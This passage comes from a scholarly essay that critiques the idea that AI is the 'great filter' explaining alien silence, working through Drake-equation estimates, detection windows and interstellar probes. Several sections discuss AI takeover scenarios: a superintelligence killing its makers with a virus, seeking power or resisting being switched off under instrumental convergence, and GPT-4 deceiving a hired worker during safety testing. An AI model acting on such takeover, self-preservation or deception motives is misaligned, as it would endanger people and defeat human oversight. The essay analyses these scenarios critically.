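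Bailey drops climate change from his list because it is slow enough for a civilisation to respond. He drops nuclear weapons because they need rare expertise, because governments restrict their spread and fear retaliation, and because we have already survived them. A few of these are good reasons to think that a civilisation could escape, but the last is survivorship bias again, because every civilisation that has not yet had a nuclear war can say the same, however great the risk it ran. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was still more than four times their highest limit for all natural causes together.

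Bailey expects the filter to be something that happens too quickly for anyone to respond. A fast AI takeover might fit, but people have warned about that as well as about climate change, so advance warning alone does not distinguish the two.

Even if all these dismissals were right, Bailey's argument by elimination would work only if his list of possible filters were complete. His list omits engineered disease, which Sotos had already proposed as a filter that every technical species would face. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) finds no known cause that would kill with near-perfect reliability at the same stage on almost every planet, but adds that we can't exclude causes nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worked from humanity's total survival time because they doubted that anyone could list every natural hazard.

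Ruling out other candidates does little to show that AI is the filter, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose we give a 50% chance to a filter in our evolutionary past, and 10% each to natural disasters, climate change, nuclear war, AI, and everything that Bailey leaves out. If we then rule out natural disasters, climate change and nuclear war, the probability that AI is the filter rises from 10% to 14%, while the probability of a filter in our past rises to 71%. AI becomes the leading candidate only if we have already ruled out an early filter, and Bailey's main ground for doing so is the claim that Earth is average.

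### The case against AI itself

Bailey has separate reasons to think AI is dangerous. Deep-learning systems sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, and nobody can fully explain how they reach their outputs. During safety testing, GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a test meant to keep machines out. Bailey compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species, and notes that the Neanderthals did not survive alongside modern humans.

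Two ideas from Bostrom support the comparison. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very capable AI need not have goals we would recognise as good. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals would benefit from many of the same things, including surviving, gaining resources and power, and improving themselves. An AI that could rewrite its own code might therefore make itself far more capable than people, and then compete with them.

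These may be good reasons to worry about AI, but they would be just as strong if we had detected many alien signals. Instrumental convergence is also the basis of the visibility objection, since an AI that seeks resources has a reason to spread, as the modern humans who outlasted the Neanderthals did.

Bailey concedes that there is no astrobiological evidence that AI is the filter, but suggests that we would have some if we discovered an artificial intelligence in space with no sign of its biological makers. Such a discovery would suggest that machines outlive the species that build them, but it would also be a sign of an alien civilisation, and the AI filter is meant to explain why we have found none.

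The essay's most dramatic suggestion is that the filter might be a hostile AI from another world, now moving through the cosmos and destroying any biological rivals that reveal themselves. Such an AI would be expanding through space, so the visibility objection applies to it directly, and Bailey doesn't explain why we would have failed to notice it. This hypothesis also differs from the one in which each civilisation's own AI destroys it, because a single expanding AI could silence a whole region, whatever the other civilisations there had built. The threat to us would then come from another civilisation's AI, which Bailey's proposed moratorium on some AI research would not stop.

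## Michael Garrett's calculation, 2024

Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics at the University of Manchester, made the idea widely known with *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), published in *Acta Astronautica*. He cited Bailey's essay, which did not estimate how many civilisations AI would have to destroy or how soon after they learned to use radio, and supplied figures. Garrett proposed that AI typically ends a technical civilisation within 200 years, before it can settle other planets, and used the Drake equation to calculate how many such civilisations our galaxy would then hold.

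### Two routes to ruin and a race

Garrett assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that they develop AI, and later superintelligence, early in their technical history. He takes it as given that life is common, which Bailey had at least tried to argue, and so rules out an early filter from the start.

AI could then ruin a civilisation in two ways. The first is war while AI still depends on its makers. Rival groups turn AI into weapons, and because it makes decisions so quickly, a conflict can grow far beyond what anyone intended. Garrett's example is a global nuclear war that starts with an incident involving autonomous weapons or automated defence decisions and destroys both the AI and its makers.

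The second way is elimination by a superintelligence that no longer needs its makers. Garrett suggests that a machine concerned with efficient computation might regard living beings as a nuisance because they take up energy and space, and could quickly kill them, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. He thinks people are unlikely to stay useful by merging with the machines, because bodies need complicated maintenance, wear out quickly and process little information.

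Both dangers are greatest while a civilisation lives on one planet. A civilisation on several planets could survive a disaster on one and learn from it, and could test advanced AI in isolation. But Garrett expects superintelligence to arrive first. It might be only a few decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades, possibly centuries.

Garrett argues that AI improves with data and computing power, whereas spaceflight has to overcome limits on energy and materials and the harshness of space. These conditions apply beyond Earth, which makes this the paper's best argument for expecting civilisations everywhere to develop advanced AI before they settle other planets. He adds that AI will probably be a key tool for settling other planets, in which case few civilisations could do so first even if they tried.

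### One or two civilisations at a time

Garrett divides the first six factors of the Drake equation into two groups of three. The three astronomical factors give the number of habitable planets that form in the galaxy each year. Garrett takes a value of about 0.1 from Prantzos (2020), *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*. Over its history the galaxy has made about eight stars a year. Roughly a tenth of them have a suitable mass, close to the Sun's, and about a fifth of those have a planet somewhat like Earth in size and orbit. The product is 0.16, which Prantzos rounds to 0.1. Prantzos calls the one-fifth optimistic, but also leaves out red dwarfs, the most common stars, and including them could make the total ten or twenty times larger.

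The biological factors are the chances that life, intelligence and advanced technology appear. For all three together Garrett again uses 0.1. He describes this as a highly optimistic value that astronomers often assume, and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The equation becomes

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations in the galaxy at a time.

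*Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* treats the equation as the ratio of a civilisation's lifetime to the average time between new civilisations. With Garrett's values, a new civilisation appears in the galaxy about once a century and lasts one or two centuries.

Garrett told the space-news website Inside Outer Space that such civilisations would come and go "without ever overlapping in time". But the figures in his calculation imply that they usually would overlap. If one appears every century on average and each lasts 200 years, a civilisation shares part of its life with about four others. They still could not hold a conversation, because they would typically be tens of thousands of light years apart and a signal would arrive long after the civilisation that sent it had ended.

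We would be unlikely to notice so few civilisations. Garrett points out that radio leakage like ours would be very hard to detect even from nearby stars, and that the most sensitive radio telescopes cover only a small part of the sky at once. More powerful transmissions, such as military radar, could be detected across interstellar distances, but only if a telescope happened to be pointing the right way. He concludes, correctly, that a short lifetime is "not inconsistent" with the failure of searches so far, but many other lifetimes are also consistent with that failure.

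### Where the lifetime comes from

Garrett explained how he arrived at L in an article for the public, The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*. Humans became able to send and receive interstellar signals in about 1960, and he expected superintelligence in about 2040. From that 80-year gap, he put the typical lifetime at under 100 years, somewhat less than in the paper. The figure is therefore based on a single civilisation, which still exists, and on a forecast of when AI will become dangerous to it, rather than on astronomical observations.

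*The Case for Technosignatures*, which Garrett cites, warns that humanity may be a poor guide to how long other civilisations last. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* models recovery after a collapse. This also matters for Garrett's first route, because a nuclear war could kill nearly everyone and still leave enough people to rebuild within a few thousand years. L would then have to count every period in which the civilisation's technology was active.

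Garrett could not have derived his value of L from the fact that we have found no alien civilisations. The table shows the equation's results for other values of L, with his figure of 0.1 for the astronomical factors unchanged. The distances come from a formula in Prantzos that assumes civilisations are spread evenly through a disk the size of the galaxy.

| Biological factors | L in years | A new civilisation every | N | Typical distance between civilisations |
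|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 100 years | 2 | 57,000 light years |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 100 years | 100 | 8,000 light years |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100 years | 1,000 | 3,000 light years |
| one in a million | 1 million | 10 million years | 0.1 | usually no other |

Radio searches cannot distinguish between the first three rows if civilisations leak radio waves as weakly as we do, because nobody could detect such leakage from 3,000 light years away. The absence of visitors doesn't distinguish between them well either. If the thousand civilisations in the third row each spread outwards at a thousandth of the speed of light for as long as they lasted, another of Prantzos's formulas implies that they would together occupy less than one ten-thousandth of the galaxy at any time. So even with Garrett's generous assumptions about biology, we would expect to find about as little evidence of aliens if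 civilisations lasted 100,000 years as if they lasted 200, provided that hardly any lasted much longer than 100,000.

In the last row, N is low without any early disaster. Civilisations last a million years, but the biological factors multiply to one in a million, which gives an N of only 0.1. Prantzos interprets a value below one as the share of time in which the galaxy contains a civilisation, so here it would be empty for about nine-tenths of its history. Each civilisation would exist alone, with others before and after it.

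This degree of rarity explains the lack of signals better than the lack of colonists, because a thousand such civilisations would still have arisen over ten billion years, and any of them might have spread. For the galaxy to have produced only about one civilisation ever, the biological factors would have to multiply to about one in a billion, which is well within the range of uncertainty that Sandberg and colleagues set out in 2018.

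Garrett's optimistic values make it easier to argue that AI is the filter, because with the biologists' values there might be no other civilisation for AI to destroy. He introduces them with the words "even if", as though they made his task harder. They do make it harder to explain why a radio search finds so little, but a short lifetime leaves few civilisations to detect even with those values.

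*Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) reaches the same result without assuming that civilisations are destroyed. It again uses 0.01 and 100 to 200 years to get one or two civilisations, but the years now measure how long a civilisation's technology stays detectable to us. The civilisation itself could survive beyond that.

### A hundred million failures

An average lifetime of 200 years is not enough to explain the silence if a few civilisations escape. Garrett writes that "almost all" technical civilisations collapse, without saying how many exceptions the explanation can tolerate. His own values allow us to work it out. If 0.01 civilisations arise each year and the galaxy is about 10¹⁰ years old, the total so far is

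0.01 × 10¹⁰ = 10⁸

or a hundred million civilisations. (This total is a calculation from the paper's values and does not appear in the paper. Leaving out the galaxy's first five billion years, to allow time for evolution, would only halve it.)

If AI destroyed 99% of these civilisations, a million would have survived. If it destroyed 99.9999%, about a hundred would have survived and been free to spread. The odds that none survived would be at least even only if each civilisation's chance of survival were about one in 144 million or lower. Garrett also cites the lack of civilisations that span whole galaxies as support for a filter. If his values hold for the 100,000 galaxies in the waste-heat survey he cites, about 10¹³ civilisations have arisen there, and none has come to use nearly all of its galaxy's starlight.

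A few survivors would also greatly raise the average lifetime, as they do with Sagan's figures. If one civilisation in a million survived for a billion years and the rest lasted 200 years, N would rise from 2 to 12, and ten of the twelve would be extremely old.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a 2026 reply to Garrett and others, estimates how far a single surviving civilisation could spread. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather within hours. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach all of the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light years. If the probes built a few successors at each stop, the civilisation could fill the part of the galaxy within its reach in about ten million years. On this view, AI makes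 the Fermi paradox harder to solve, because automated industry removes the need to send living colonists.

Garrett's physical argument makes it plausible that AI usually comes before settlement of another planet, but his explanation needs that to happen a hundred million times in a row. He puts AI a few decades away and settlement many decades away, so the gap may be no more than a century. Some civilisations would have a second habitable world nearby or weaker gravity to escape, and others would be slow to invent computers. Suppose, as an illustration, that AI comes first by 100 years on average and that the gap varies between planets along a bell curve. For even odds that no civilisation ever settled another planet before developing AI, the standard deviation would have to be less than 18 years. It is hard to believe that the histories of a hundred million alien species would vary so little.

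A steady yearly risk, as in Sotos's model of engineered disease, would destroy civilisations too slowly for Garrett's argument. With a mean lifetime of 200 years, 8% of civilisations are still alive after 500 years, and it takes about 3,700 years to reduce a hundred million to one. But Garrett thinks that settling other planets might take only decades or centuries, and millions of civilisations would survive long enough to do it. His filter therefore has to destroy almost every civilisation in a short period around the arrival of advanced AI.

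### Machines that have to disappear as well

The visibility objection, by then fourteen years old, applies particularly strongly to Garrett's second route because he states its main premise himself. He writes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space exploration and might spread throughout the galaxy, despite the long journeys and harsh environment. He then takes the absence of civilisations that span many stars as further evidence of a filter that stops technical civilisations within a few centuries, but this inference works only if the filter stops the machines too.

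Garrett also notes that many people expect any extraterrestrial intelligence we meet to be a machine. He cites *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020), which applies the Drake equation twice, once to biological civilisations and once to the artificial intelligences they create. De Visscher drew the factors at random from wide ranges and included an extra requirement for machines, that a biological civilisation must first build them. In the main calculation, biological civilisations had a median lifetime of 1,000 years and machines a median of a million. The galaxy contained at least one detectable artificial intelligence in 48% of cases, only detectable biological civilisations in 16%, and neither in 36%. When the machines' median lifetime was raised to 100 million years, the share of cases with a detectable artificial intelligence rose to 75%.

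Like Garrett's, these lifetimes are assumptions, and De Visscher deliberately left out very low chances of life beginning. Machine civilisations are numerous in the calculation largely because they are assumed to last longer. When De Visscher gave both kinds of civilisation the same range of lifetimes, the median number of biological civilisations was about a hundred times the median number of artificial ones. If both kinds die within a few centuries, as Garrett supposes, most civilisations in the galaxy at any time are probably biological.

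Garrett does say that the machines are destroyed too. In the paper's conclusion he mentions calamities that end both a biological civilisation and its artificial successor, and in The Conversation he describes rival military AI systems that fight until they have destroyed everything, including themselves. This is plausible for the first route, because a nuclear war would wreck the industry that AI still depends on at that stage.

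It is much less believable for the second route. By Garrett's own description, a superintelligence does not need its makers, and a virus would kill them but leave their factories intact. He does not explain what would then destroy the superintelligence or stop it from travelling. If only one civilisation in a million ended this way and left a machine able to travel, there would have been about a hundred such machines in the galaxy's history. The paper would therefore explain the silence better if it dropped superintelligence and kept only the war.

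Paul Gilster raised the same difficulty on his blog, Centauri Dreams, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024). He accepted that a window of 100 to 200 years might apply to biological civilisations, but argued that we should be able to see the activities of the machines that replaced them. He also thought Garrett was too pessimistic in calling it probable that every technical civilisation will badly misjudge AI. In Gilster's view, that judgement largely reflects our own outlook, and we may not be able to model what an alien species would value.

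Several readers criticised Garrett more bluntly. One complained that he had assumed his conclusion and fitted the reasoning to it, and thought it illogical that AI would help with space technology but never explore space for itself. Another wrote that AI "does not solve the Fermi paradox, it strengthens it", because intelligence would spread into the galaxy whether or not its makers survived.

A third reader at Centauri Dreams asked why an AI able to destroy humanity would stay on the home planet, when it could use humanity's own space technology to hunt down the settlers. This is a serious problem for Garrett's explanation, which requires an AI that is dangerous only on the planet where it was built. Settling other planets protects people from such an AI, so the filter fails wherever settlers leave in time. Settlement offers little protection against an AI that can pursue them, but that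 AI can travel through space and so is a poor candidate for the filter.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* takes Garrett's warning about a short window for settlement more seriously, and recommends self-copying machines as the quickest way to build up industry in space. But it also points out that a filter is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox if it comes after such machines, because the probes would carry on. It expects the technology to emerge within about a century of radio. If that is typical, a disaster 100 to 200 years after a civilisation's first transmissions might come too late to keep the galaxy quiet. The machines also need capable AI to run them, so the technology that is supposed to end the civilisation would also help its probes to leave.

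### What can be said for the paper

Garrett can fairly reply that he was exploring a hypothesis, not attempting a proof as much of this criticism assumes. He gave the paper a question as its title, said in the abstract that he would examine a hypothesis, and presented the idea to the public as a "what if". Advanced Science News' *Could AI be the reason we haven't encountered alien civilizations?* (2024) called the paper sensational but described its scenario as a worst case. A hypothesis can be worth considering without astronomical evidence, and this one identifies a problem that many civilisations could plausibly share, since AI may be easier to build than a settlement on another planet. The complaint that Garrett assumed his conclusion is also too strong, because he assumed that civilisations arise and build AI, and argued separately that AI would destroy them.

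Garrett makes a good case that, if detectable civilisations are few and short-lived, searches should cover much more of the sky at once. Sensitive instruments that study a small patch of sky would nearly always miss such civilisations, whatever makes their detectable period short.

The rest of the paper is less tentative. Garrett writes that without practical regulation there is "every reason to believe" that AI could be a major threat to all technical civilisations, and he ends by calling for strict global rules. The Drake equation only converted the 200 years into a number of civilisations, but a reader could easily think that it had produced the 200-year figure.

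The hypothesis is easier to defend if AI accounts for only part of the filter. If the biological factors multiply to one in a million instead of 0.1, the galaxy would have produced about a thousand civilisations. There would then be even odds that none escaped if each had about a one in 1,400 chance of escaping. AI would still be very dangerous, but it would no longer have to stop a hundred million civilisations without exception. However, biology would then account for most of the filter.

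## Machines that survive but are not seen, 2023–2026

By 2025 Michael Garrett had proposed a second explanation for the silence, one that doesn't require civilisations to die out. He suggested that AI speeds up a civilisation's technology so much that our instruments can detect it only briefly. The civilisation may then last for millions of years, run by its makers or by machines that have replaced them. If so, the visibility objection is somewhat weaker, because an AI that outlived its makers might use technology that we don't know how to look for.

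Other writers suggest that the machines' motives explain why we don't see them. The machines may not want to spread, or may spread in ways too small for us to notice. These writers avoid Garrett's earlier difficulty of explaining how the machines disappear along with their makers, but they have to explain why long-lived machines have left no trace, and how many exceptions there could be before the explanation fails.

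### Twenty doublings

In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett treats a civilisation's technological level as a single quantity, K, that grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(αt)

K₀ is the level at the start, t is the number of years since then, and α is the growth rate per year. We can detect the civilisation only while K lies between two limits. Below Kmin, its technology is too weak to show up across interstellar distances. Above Kmax, it relies on something that our surveys miss, perhaps beams of neutrinos or physical principles that nobody here has discovered. The civilisation reaches the lower limit at t₁ = ln(Kmin/K₀)/α and the upper one at t₂ = ln(Kmax/K₀)/α. Subtracting one from the other gives the detection window, the years during which its technology is of a kind our instruments can detect:

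τ = ln(Kmax/Kmin) / α

Garrett estimates that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, which makes the logarithm about 14. A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings, so the window is 20 times the doubling time. The last column below shows the window multiplied by 0.01, Garrett's figure for the other Drake factors.

| Doubling time | Garrett's example | α per year | Detection window | Detectable civilisations in the galaxy |
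|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | pre-industrial growth | 0.007 | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | the late twentieth century | 0.03 | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | the early AI era | 0.14 | 100 years | 1 |
| under 1 year | machines that improve themselves | over 0.7 | under 20 years | under 0.2 |

The millionfold range is a guess, but the result depends on it only weakly. A range of 10¹⁵ would make each window two and a half times as long. Better instruments would raise the upper limit, but this would also lengthen the window slowly. Even if our ability to detect new technologies improved as fast as other civilisations invented them, the window would lengthen by only one year every year. With one new civilisation a century, that would add one detectable civilisation per century.

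In *SETI's blind spot*, Garrett (2026) credits the basic idea to Carl Sagan, who argued in 1973 that civilisations far ahead of ours would use technologies and laws of nature not yet accessible to us. Sagan put the limit of detection at about a thousand years ahead of us. Garrett instead makes the length of the detection window depend on the speed of progress, and therefore on AI.

It isn't clear that K measures anything. Garrett takes the slower doubling times from Buckminster Fuller, who estimated that human knowledge doubled about every century until 1900 and every 25 years by 1950. Even if those estimates are right, a planet does not become harder to see from space because its inhabitants know more.

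The figure of under 20 years also requires technology to double at least once a year from the moment it becomes detectable, but a civilisation like ours has radio long before it has advanced AI. If technology doubled every 25 years for the first 75 years of radio and once a year after that, the first three doublings would take 75 years and the other 17 would take 17, making the window 92 years. The 2026 paper does call the constant rate a first approximation and notes that the whole history of growth determines the window. With a history like ours, though, most of the window comes before the machines take over, so making them faster hardly shortens it.

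Garrett's evidence that technology drops out of view as it advances comes from our own transmissions. Between about 1930 and 1990, a few powerful transmitters produced most of the Earth's radio signature, in narrow bands that a distant telescope could pick out. Billions of weak digital devices have since taken over, but most searches still look for the older kind of signal. This is a good reason to change the searches, but weak evidence that advanced civilisations disappear. Simulations that Garrett cites suggest that an advanced civilisation could still detect the combined leakage from Earth's mobile networks and radars. Garrett also allows that an AI that wanted to be noticed might build much stronger beacons than ours and so remain detectable.

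### The same number from opposite futures

With τ in place of L, a window of 100 to 200 years gives the same one or two detectable civilisations as Garrett's 2024 calculation, but the two papers imply very different total numbers of civilisations. If civilisations die after a century, about one exists at any time. If they last a million years and are detectable for a century, about 10,000 exist and we could detect one of them.

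A radio survey would find equally little in either galaxy, so finding nothing is not evidence for one over the other. Garrett's account of what happens to the machines has also changed. In the 2024 paper, calamities destroy them along with their makers. In 2025, Garrett writes that if humanity fails to control AI, a civilisation of machines might go on evolving and expanding without us, and cites the 2024 paper as one reason to think control may fail. Garrett proposes this "transcendence filter" as an alternative to the explanations that civilisations are rare or destroy themselves. The change came from a new model of what the last factor in the Drake equation measures, not from a new observation.

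For radio, the explanation does not have to cover every civilisation. Garrett points out that growth rates probably vary across the galaxy and that searches would mostly find the slow growers. If nine civilisations in ten double their technology every year and one in ten every century, the average window is 218 years, and slow growers make up 92% of the civilisations we could detect. That still gives only about two detectable civilisations, which is consistent with how little of the search space anyone has examined.

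Because of the same averaging, a few long-lasting signals can greatly lengthen the average window. Both papers mention beacons that might keep transmitting for thousands of years after their builders had moved on to something else. If one civilisation in a thousand left a beacon that ran for a million years, the average window would grow from 100 years to 1,100. The galaxy would then contain about 11 detectable sources, ten of them old beacons. Garrett remarks that we might expect to have found such beacons already, but radio searches could easily have missed ten. The beacons are a greater problem for the claim that the short window is "robust", because rare exceptions could account for most detectable sources.

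### Heat is harder to outgrow than radio

Garrett admits that very large structures would not fit the window. A Dyson sphere might last for millions of years, and it would give off waste heat whatever technology its owners used, because energy is conserved. Both papers therefore recommend looking for such signs, along with broadband radio emission and anything else in survey data that natural processes do not explain.

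A civilisation that uses as much energy as humanity does now would have to double its use about 44 times to need the whole output of a star like the Sun. If its energy use grew in step with its technology, doubling every five years, it would pass out of Garrett's window after a century and need its entire star about 120 years later. Radio telescopes would stop being able to detect it shortly before infrared telescopes could. A civilisation can stay hidden only if its energy use levels off long before its technology does.

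Garrett suggests that machines would stop advancing because waste heat would eventually make a planet too hot. That limit applies to life on a planet, but machines could move their industry into space and spread it out. An account in which machines survive and advance therefore needs some other reason for them to stop.

The surveys of single stars leave room for some civilisations to have built Dyson spheres. Garrett's values imply a hundred million civilisations, or one for every thousand stars in the galaxy. Project Hephaistos found that fewer than one nearby star in 50,000 can have a nearly complete Dyson sphere. If civilisations are spread evenly among the stars, at most about one in fifty can have built such a sphere and kept it until now.

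A civilisation that surrounded nearly every star in its galaxy would be far easier to detect, and the waste-heat surveys rule out any such civilisation. The detection window therefore cannot explain why we see none, and the explanation must depend entirely on what the machines choose to do.

*Exponential Solitude*, a LessWrong essay of 2026, compares a civilisation a million years behind its neighbour to oysters trying to send a message to humans. It adds that two civilisations that develop at different speeds would be equals only for an instant. Such a gap may rule out conversation, but a civilisation too advanced for our instruments to detect could presumably still detect us and come here. Its absence from the Solar System therefore needs a separate explanation.

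### Whether machines would want to spread

The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of living brains but not of electronic ones. Machines may overtake humans within a century or two and then last for billions of years. If this is typical, most intelligence in the galaxy is electronic. It needs neither water nor air, and it may prefer deep space to a planet's surface, partly because large structures are easier to build without gravity.

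Rees and Livio think that machines lasting for billions of years would make the silence little harder to explain, because we expect aliens to be aggressive and expansionist only by analogy with ourselves. Darwinian selection rewarded such behaviour in our ancestors. Machines would design their successors instead of evolving by natural selection, so they "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and might lead quiet, contemplative lives.

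It is hard to dispute that this is possible. But it explains the silence only if it is true of practically every machine civilisation, and Rees and Livio give no reason to expect that. They also predict that we will be unable to fathom the machines' motives, so we have little basis for confidence that all of them stay at home. Rees and Livio evidently think some might not, since they advise astronomers to look for Dyson spheres and for artefacts in the Solar System.

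The premise about natural selection is doubtful too. Selection acts on anything, living or not, that makes copies of itself, if the copies differ in ways that affect how many further copies they make. A machine civilisation confined to one place might prevent this by checking every copy. Once it had copies around other stars, a correction would take years to reach the nearest of them and up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. In the meantime, each copy would have to adapt to local materials and sources of energy, and the lineages most prone to travel would leave the most descendants. Machines can reliably escape natural selection only if they do not spread, so escaping it can't explain why they never spread.

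A more direct objection applies if the machines killed their makers. It would be odd for an AI aggressive enough to do that to have no interest in anything beyond its makers' planet. It might have killed them to get resources, to remove a rival, or to prevent anyone from switching it off. The first motive would also give it a reason to go to other stars, and the other two would give it a reason to worry about who else might be there.

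An AI that killed people without spreading to other stars would be odd, but it is possible. An AI whose only task was to run a city's power supply might kill people because they interfered, and have no use for other stars. To carry on indefinitely, it would have to leave when its own star died, but it could move once without multiplying. A few AIs might behave this way. For this to be the usual outcome, AIs would nearly always have to be both willing to kill and not inclined to expand, and these two traits seem to conflict.

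Rees and Livio's suggestion is much more plausible if the machines succeed their makers peacefully, or if the makers gradually become machines themselves. But in either case AI has not destroyed anybody, so the silence gives us no reason to expect extinction. If AI does destroy its makers and the sky is still empty, then either the machines perish too, or few civilisations in the galaxy, perhaps none before ours, ever built them. The second possibility requires no assumption about how machines behave.

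### Empires and backups

A civilisation might also stay at home because it already has enough. The millionth star might add almost nothing to its prospects, even though the first would transform them. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov published a related idea in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026. According to Sergey Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a paper written partly in reply, Popov argues that civilisations hand more of their largest decisions to AI as they become too complicated for their members to manage. If the desire to settle the galaxy comes mainly from prestige, romance or other irrational motives, a rational AI would see no point in it.

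Popov's proposal has an advantage over simply assuming that machines are peaceful, because it gives different civilisations a common reason to make the same choice. It also allows the machines' makers to survive. Ivliev notes that the astronomer Rudolf Albrecht came close to this idea in 1988, when he warned that humans might become passengers in the conquest of space and that the technology needed for expansion could change the motives for it.

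The weakness in Popov's argument is its use of the word "rational". Rational agents choose good means to their ends, but their ends can differ. Two rational AIs may disagree about whether to settle the galaxy if one wants to understand a single planet thoroughly and the other wants as many living things as possible to exist. Popov's argument counts against expansion for the sake of glory, but it does not show that every AI would lack other reasons to expand, and Ivliev proposes several.

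One reason to send probes to other planetary systems is insurance, because a civilisation in a single system can lose everything to one disaster, such as a war or a failure of its own AI. Probes could carry copies of its knowledge, the genomes of its species and the means to rebuild. They could also study living planets more closely than any telescope could. Although Popov questions why a rational AI would want a galactic empire, Ivliev sees no reason for it to refuse to make backups.

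Such probes become affordable once a civilisation has what Ivliev calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. This means that AI can design, run, repair and extend industry away from the home planet with little help from living beings. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point. Ivliev's 12.5 gigawatt-hours for a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light come from the usual formula for kinetic energy:

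½mv² = ½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

At 10% of light speed, the energy is a hundred times greater. At the lower speed, crossing the galaxy takes 10⁷ years without stops. If the probes paused for a thousand years after every ten light years, the crossing would take only twice as long.

Energy is probably the easiest requirement to meet. Ivliev's calculation does not include braking, and a probe that arrives at 3,000 kilometres a second has to slow down before it can build anything. It then has to make successors from whatever it finds, starting with 10 kilograms of equipment. Nobody has built a machine that can do this on Earth, let alone on an asteroid. Ivliev assumes only two or three successors per probe and allows for frequent failures, which would still produce between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

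Ivliev puts the case for launching as an inequality:

pV > c

Here p is the probability, per billion years, of a disaster that would end a civilisation with no backup, V is the value the civilisation places on its survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the probes. Since c is tiny, almost any risk seems to justify the expense.

But the inequality leaves out two things. A backup may fail to preserve what the civilisation cares about, and the probes may be dangerous themselves, for instance if their descendants become rivals. If s is the probability that the backup works and r is the probability that the probes cause a disaster of their own, the condition becomes

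(ps − r)V > c

With p at 10% and s at one half, the probes are worth launching only if r is below 5%. Above that, a civilisation should refuse them even if building them took no resources. Popov's AI could therefore reject expansion because it values its survival highly, not just because it is uninterested.

Ivliev would reduce the danger by limiting the copying, with regular checks and the power to shut down any outpost, or by sending probes that do not copy themselves. This is reasonable, but it affects how many civilisations must have declined to send probes. Probes that keep copying themselves can come from anywhere in the galaxy, so on Garrett's values all hundred million civilisations must have declined to send them. Probes that cannot copy themselves might reach only the 10,000 or so target systems that Ivliev counts within 100 light years. On the same values from Garrett, about ten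 civilisations would ever have arisen that close to us. If each had a 7% chance of sending a probe here, there would be an even chance that none had done so.

If most civilisations choose not to send probes, that is therefore enough to explain why we have received no simple probe from nearby. Explaining the absence of self-replicating probes requires every civilisation to make that choice. Many biologists suspect that the biological steps towards a civilisation are far less likely than assumed here. If the biological factors were one in a million instead of 0.1, the chance that even one civilisation had ever arisen within 100 light years would be about one in ten thousand, and civilisations' choices would hardly matter in explaining the lack of nearby probes.

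### Expansion that leaves little to find

Ivliev concludes that no old, stable civilisation with this kind of industry has arisen near enough to reach us, because some such civilisations would have expanded. The filter must then come before that stage. It might be AI, but it might equally be the origin of life or any other earlier step. Ivliev accepts that life and intelligence may be rare.

On this account, successful expansion would be slow and sparse and would use little energy. That explains why the waste-heat surveys found nothing, but it weakens the inference that nobody has come. Ivliev treats the absence of alien artefacts here as informative, and objects that a hidden presence would require every probe to stay below the limits of detection. A dead 10-kilogram machine on an asteroid would stay below them even if it wasn't designed to hide. A hidden presence also requires the more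 demanding assumption that no outpost in billions of years went on to build something large.

The search for small machines has barely begun. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes a project that applies AI models to the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter's pictures of the Moon. The models have already picked out debris from human missions. If we had only a 1% chance of noticing an old probe by now, not having noticed one lowers the odds that it is here by just 1%. A search that had a 90% chance of finding a probe, but found nothing, would lower the odds by 90%.

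Quiet expansion also changes the earlier example with four possible fates for civilisations. There, the empty sky counted against AI that kills its makers and spreads, because we would probably have seen it. If everything that spreads does so quietly, an empty sky is certain under all four fates, so observing one does not change their probabilities. The probability of an AI catastrophe stays at 35%, including 30 percentage points for AI that spreads.

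## From alien silence to AI regulation, 2023–2026

Bailey and Garrett both used the silence to advise governments. Their advice is sound only if AI explains the silence and a civilisation that sees the danger can do something about it. The second claim is hard to defend if AI has destroyed nearly every civilisation before ours.

### What Bailey and Garrett asked for

Bailey thought it prudent to consider "a global moratorium on some forms of AI research", but did not say which forms. He wanted the United States to lead the effort, and its intelligence agencies to study the risks with allies "from the perspective of the Great Filter". He based his case for haste on a forecast by users of the prediction website Metaculus, not on astronomy. They then expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2044, with a median of 2032.

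In *Acta Astronautica*, Garrett called for strict global regulation and faster progress towards settling other planets. He described regulation as "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve", because countries have different priorities and some would be tempted to bend the rules. He added that AI researchers are hard to supervise because they are numerous and work in almost every field, and that the technology would probably outpace any rules governments agreed on. Garrett did not propose a law, treaty or agency to overcome these obstacles.

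He also writes that lifetimes of 100 to 200 years underline the need to control AI. This argument is circular, because he got those lifetimes by assuming that AI destroys civilisations early.

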